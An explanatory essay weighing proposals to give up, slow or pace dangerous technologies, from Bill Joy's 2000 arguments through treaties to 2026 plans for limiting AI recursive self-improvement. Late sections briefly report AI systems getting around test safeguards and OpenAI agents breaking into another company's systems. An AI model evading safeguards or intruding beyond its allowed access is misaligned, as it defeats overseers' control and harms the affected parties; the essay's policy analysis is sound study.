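The superforecasters in METR's survey doubted the most extreme outcomes partly because they expected people to intervene. Joy wanted people to intervene much earlier, before anyone had built the dangerous machines. He proposed this after rejecting two alternatives, escape and defence.

### Escape and shields

Some people wanted to colonise the galaxy as soon as possible, using probes that would copy themselves as they travelled between stars. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people who stayed behind, and suspected that the emigrants would take their problems with them. A distant colony would be safe from an accident on Earth, so escape might save the species, but it would not help almost everyone alive now.

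Drexler had proposed defending the natural world with tiny machines that would act as an immune system, hunting down dangerous replicators. Joy thought such a shield might attack living things, as a faulty immune system attacks its own body. He also thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the original threat.

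His example was the American plan of the 1980s to shoot down Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke thought local defences might let through only a few per cent, but he called a shield over the whole country "nonsense." A shield that stopped 97% of 10,000 warheads would still let 300 through.

Missile defence is a poor model for disease control, though. A missile defence has one chance to stop each warhead, while doctors can keep fighting an outbreak after it starts. They don't have to catch every case, because an epidemic dies out once each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Joy's argument is stronger for something that spreads faster than people can respond.

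### What Joy wanted to give up

Joy proposed to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." Some critics took him to mean all of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, but he also wrote that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if developed carefully. He seems to have wanted to give up only parts of these fields, but he never said which parts.

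He expected checking compliance to be difficult but possible. Inspectors would need a system like the one for biological weapons, but much larger, and would have to examine computer networks as well as laboratories. Forbidden work is harder to detect when it resembles legitimate work. For example, a laboratory that grows a virus for a vaccine may use the same equipment as one that grows it for a weapon.

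Companies would therefore have to reveal much more about their research. Joy suggested new legal protection for their inventions, so that they wouldn't lose their trade secrets by being open, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so caused them great personal harm. Whistleblowers matter because an inspector may not be able to tell what a room full of equipment is for, but the people who work there know.

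In a later article for *The Washington Post*, Joy also proposed an international body to examine new technologies in public, and stricter liability, with companies insuring themselves against the harm they might cause. Liability works badly for the worst cases, as Joy concedes in a note to his original essay, because no company could pay for the destruction of the biosphere and no one would be alive to sue.

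### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil often defended Joy against people who thought the dangerous technologies were impossible. But in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that a broad ban would deny treatment to people with cancer and other diseases, and that it would be "economic suicide" for any company or country that obeyed it. It would also drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. In *The Singularity Is Near* he added that only a totalitarian government could enforce such a ban.

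He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular designs. The Foresight Institute had proposed that nanotechnologists not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" would go further by leaving the copying instructions out of the machines. Each machine would have to get the instructions from a secure central computer, so switching off that computer would stop the copying.

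These rules would prevent many accidents, but someone who wanted a weapon would ignore them. Kurzweil relied on regulators, faster defences and computer-assisted police surveillance to deal with such people. His alternative would therefore sacrifice some privacy too, though he thought it would leave most research unrestricted.

Kurzweil's evidence that defences could work was the computer virus, which also copies itself. He estimated that the harm from viruses was less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks. But a software company can send a repair to millions of machines within hours, and nobody can vaccinate millions of people that fast. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more intensely to something deadly, which is true but helps only if they have time.

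### Dyson and the freedom to experiment

Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in January 2001, where the organisers asked him to take an extreme position against restrictions. He described the debate two years later in *The Future Needs Us*, an essay in The New York Review of Books. He agreed that the dangers were real but considered Joy's remedy a form of censorship.

Dyson cited the poet John Milton, who in 1644 argued against a law that required printers to get a licence for every book. Milton knew that books could be dangerous, since Europe was fighting wars over religious doctrine. He still wanted the authorities to act against a book only "thereafter," once it had done damage. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument. The resulting rule is reasonable for experiments whose damage people could survive and repair, but not for Joy's worst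 cases.

Dyson had better evidence from the mid-1970s, when biologists had just learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Two leading biologists, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg, called for a pause, and experiments stopped everywhere for ten months. International conferences then set safety rules and forbade the most dangerous experiments. Dyson wrote that no serious health hazard had come from the work in the following 25 years.

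So he accepted that some experiments should never happen. He and Joy disagreed mainly about who should decide. The biologists had restrained themselves, while Joy wanted national or international control. Self-restraint was relatively easy for the biologists because almost no industry depended on their work, but an AI company that stopped for ten months could lose its customers.

### More's case for going faster

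Max More, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), argued that relinquishing the technologies was impossible and wrong. He said that six billion people would never agree to it, and that if only some did, they would disarm themselves and leave the weapons to the most hateful and authoritarian. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and concentrate on defences.

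More's argument works best when the danger is an enemy's weapon that better technology can stop. It works much less well when the danger is a machine that its makers can't control, because building it first doesn't protect them from it. He also put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero." That may be right, but people could delay a technology for five years without giving it up forever.

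His moral objection is harder to answer. Billions of people suffer from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and More described ageing and death as an extinction that happens one person at a time. We can make a rough estimate of what a delay would cost. About 60 million people die each year. If the technologies would otherwise prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would cost 30 million lives, out of 8.3 billion people:

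30 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.4%

If we count only people alive today, the delay would be worth it as long as it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny will side with More, while someone who thinks a year of safety work could cut it from 10% to 9% will side with Joy.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that people could decide in advance which inventions to forgo. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reports his argument that people still can't say whether cars have been good or bad on balance. This is a good reason to distrust bans on whole fields, but most people can tell without hindsight that a more contagious smallpox would be harmful.

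### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

Joy's main reason for hope was that the United States had given up biological weapons. According to Dyson, the biologist Matthew Meselson convinced his neighbour and friend Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the American programme endangered the United States more than any enemy. Meselson argued that the country would hardly ever want to use such weapons, but terrorists might steal them. Nixon ended the programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to agree. Britain followed, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned the weapons.

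The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which continued until the country collapsed in 1991. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat, and even Meselson found this plausible until he investigated in the city in 1992. A country can therefore violate a ban on a huge scale for two decades while outsiders argue about the evidence.

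The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a plan to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because inspectors might expose companies' secrets. Joy had foreseen this conflict between inspection and trade secrets a year earlier. The chemical weapons treaty of 1993 does have inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member countries had declared. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining.

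Dyson thought the world was much better off with the biological weapons treaty than without it, because the treaty gives countries legal grounds to act against a programme they discover. The precedent also shows that a country can stop first and stay safe while a rival cheats. But the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it barely wanted the biological weapons it gave up. Countries want advanced AI much more, so they would find it harder to give up.

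### The case that nobody can stop it

People who think acceleration is unavoidable usually point to competition and profit. A company that slows down loses customers and staff to its rivals, and a country that slows down may lose a military advantage. Even a company or country that wants everyone to slow down may refuse to go first.

There may also be no obvious moment to refuse. Joy wrote that great power and great danger build up through "small, individually sensible advances." An engineer who lets an AI system finish a line of code has no reason to object when it writes the whole program and later runs the experiment. At Anthropic, the share of research and development done by AI under only broad supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, and no single step marked the start of research by machines.

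The philosopher Nick Bostrom has stated a general version, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He argues that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is plausible, since a ban would have to hold indefinitely to prevent a discovery. But it leaves open when people will gain each capability, and in what order.

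Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if someone will eventually engineer a terrible virus, people will be much safer if they can already make vaccines quickly. In AI, this would mean developing reliable ways to oversee machine researchers before handing them most of the research.

### Technologies people held back

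Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that people give up or delay valuable technologies more often than technologists think. She also disputed that AI development is an arms race. She argued that a country doesn't win by being first to build a machine it can't control, so one that understood the danger could have selfish reasons to slow down. The table compares several cases.

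| Technology | What people did | What made restraint easier | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Ended the American programme, then signed a treaty | Little military use for the United States | The Soviet Union cheated for two decades |
| Joining DNA from different organisms | Paused for ten months, then set rules | A small field with little money at stake | Very well, by Dyson's account |
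| Human cloning | Banned it in many countries | Few customers and wide public disgust | No confirmed case |
| Gene-edited babies | Banned or discouraged them | Doctors' licences and wide condemnation | A Chinese scientist broke the rules in 2018 and went to prison |
| Nuclear power | Opposed new plants and tightened the rules | Large sites that need permits | It slowed sharply in some countries, while others kept building |

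Nuclear power is the closest match to AI, because it offered both profit and national advantage. Its history suggests that one country can restrain such a technology, but that it is hard to get every country to do so. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because laws determine which uses of a technology are profitable. Competition pushes companies towards whatever makes money, and governments can change what that is.

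AI research is also easier to control in one respect than the technologies Joy feared. He worried about weapons that would need only knowledge and no large facilities. An automated research workforce of millions would need enormous data centres full of chips that very few companies can make. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022.

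But better software weakens this control. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, work that needs 27,000 chips today will need 1,000 in three years. Limits on chips could therefore hold back the most advanced systems for longer than they could keep any particular ability out of reach.

### Seeing, pacing and checking

The most detailed recent proposals come from a paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They want governments to prepare ways to slow AI research, though they don't call for an immediate halt. Their reason is that an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking.

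They first want governments to see what is happening. AI companies use their newest systems internally before selling them, and current reporting laws don't properly cover that use or don't specify what to measure. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their software is improving, and how they divide spending between people and computing. These figures would also improve the poor estimates of *r* and of the bottlenecks. Outside assessors might test systems before a company used them in its own research, or they might work inside the company, as American inspectors do at nuclear power stations.

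To slow the acceleration, governments could set conditions for continuing development, such as reliable monitoring of machine researchers, or limit how much the machines' abilities may increase in a given period. They could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs without stopping others. Countries could share accident reports and pay for research on how to verify an agreement.

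Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours. Joy's proposals carry a similar risk, since whoever decides which knowledge is too dangerous gains power over everyone who wants it.

### Who wants limits?

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The published text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards in their tests.

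Campaigners have asked for limits on machine research, which testing alone doesn't impose. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) immediately and keep the limits until researchers have made it safe. He noted that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked for the same. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which three organisations released during the UN General Assembly, also called for limits.

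Others want a general slowdown or a ban:

- Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks for a global slowdown through international agreements. Its supporters include the science presenter Mark Rober and other online creators with a combined 300 million subscribers.
- *Say No To Reckless AI* would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. It would also forbid designs that let AI improve itself autonomously.
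- *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping people in charge of AI, has the backing of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

In November the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, a co-founder of the AI company xAI and several Nobel laureates signed a statement against Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which gives the campaigners' side, accuses the company of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage, and of dropping an earlier promise to pause unsafe development.

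This broad support makes restraint more politically plausible than it was in 2000, when Joy was nearly alone among technology executives. But signing a statement takes little effort. In an open letter in March 2023, tens of thousands of people asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading company stopped.

### A speed limit of 14 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), now says that AI development must slow down, for two reasons. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in one incident a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. He argues that the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks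 that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He wants laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies. The laws would also limit the overall pace of development and prevent full recursive self-improvement.

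As a first step, Anthropic promised not to use a new leading model for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If the dangerous stage is six models away, the six waits would add up to only 84 days.

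The example of a runaway in which research becomes ten times faster in 17 months gives another way to judge the waits. It takes nine doublings of software quality. If each doubling needed a new model and all progress stopped during the wait, the waits would have these effects:

| Wait per model | Added time | Total time | Most turns of the loop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17 months | No fixed limit |
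| 14 days | 4 months | 21 months | 26 |
| 60 days | 18 months | 35 months | 6 |
| 90 days | 27 months | 44 months | 4 |

These figures overstate the delay, because older models would keep working during the wait. But a long wait would set a minimum time between generations. With at most four generations a year, each doubling software quality, the gain could not exceed sixteenfold a year. That would still be faster than today's progress, but it would not keep accelerating. A 14-day wait would hardly matter until the loop was already extremely fast.

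Anthropic's promise is voluntary and requires little of the company, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept a limit that took away its lead. Karpf reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, and a speed limit for everyone could help it stay ahead. The limit could still be a good idea, but Anthropic's interest in it is a good reason for someone else to set it.

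Outside assessors have already begun work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can also redact confidential information. Assessors can find out whether a company is keeping its promises, but they can't make the company stop.

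### Washington and Beijing

The American government has both supported and opposed restraints on AI. Amodei writes that it has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates measures like embedded evaluators across the industry. In early November, President Trump said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

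In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The following month his government published a plan to spread AI through nearly the whole economy by 2030. Neither the proposal nor the plan commits China to limit research by machines.

Many other governments also want both safety and growth. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participating countries accept a "common responsibility" for safe AI and describe adopting it as a source of unprecedented economic progress.

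Amodei's plan could be hard for the Chinese government to accept. He wants to coordinate with China while keeping the restrictions on chips, and he presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the agreement would make that lead permanent. The United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to some chips or to the medical benefits of American AI.

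### What would make restraint workable?

Restraint is more practical while only a few companies can do the most advanced research and all of them need large data centres. Those conditions hold now, but better software and more chip factories would weaken them, so an agreement would be easier to enforce if countries made it soon.

Inspectors also need to distinguish forbidden research from permitted work, which was already Joy's main difficulty. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and run machine researchers in the afternoon. Assessors inside the company can see the difference, but the United States and China are unlikely to give each other's inspectors that much access. Brakel therefore wants governments to invest in hardware verification, which would let a country prove how its chips had been used without handing over its software. Nobody has yet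 shown that this works on the scale a treaty would need.

How quickly inspectors must detect a secret project depends on how strong the feedback loop is. If it is weak, the project gains a modest lead and other countries have time to respond. If it is strong, a few months could be decisive, and the two decades that the Soviet biological programme stayed in operation would be far too long.

An agreement would need less trust if governments believed that uncontrolled machine research endangered the country doing it. Nixon could give up American biological weapons without trusting the Soviet Union because he had concluded that the weapons were a danger to Americans. American and Chinese leaders would also have a reason to hold back, even if the other side might cheat, if they came to see runaway AI research as a danger to their own countries. But if they see it mainly as a way to win, each will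 suspect the other of cheating and be tempted to cheat first.
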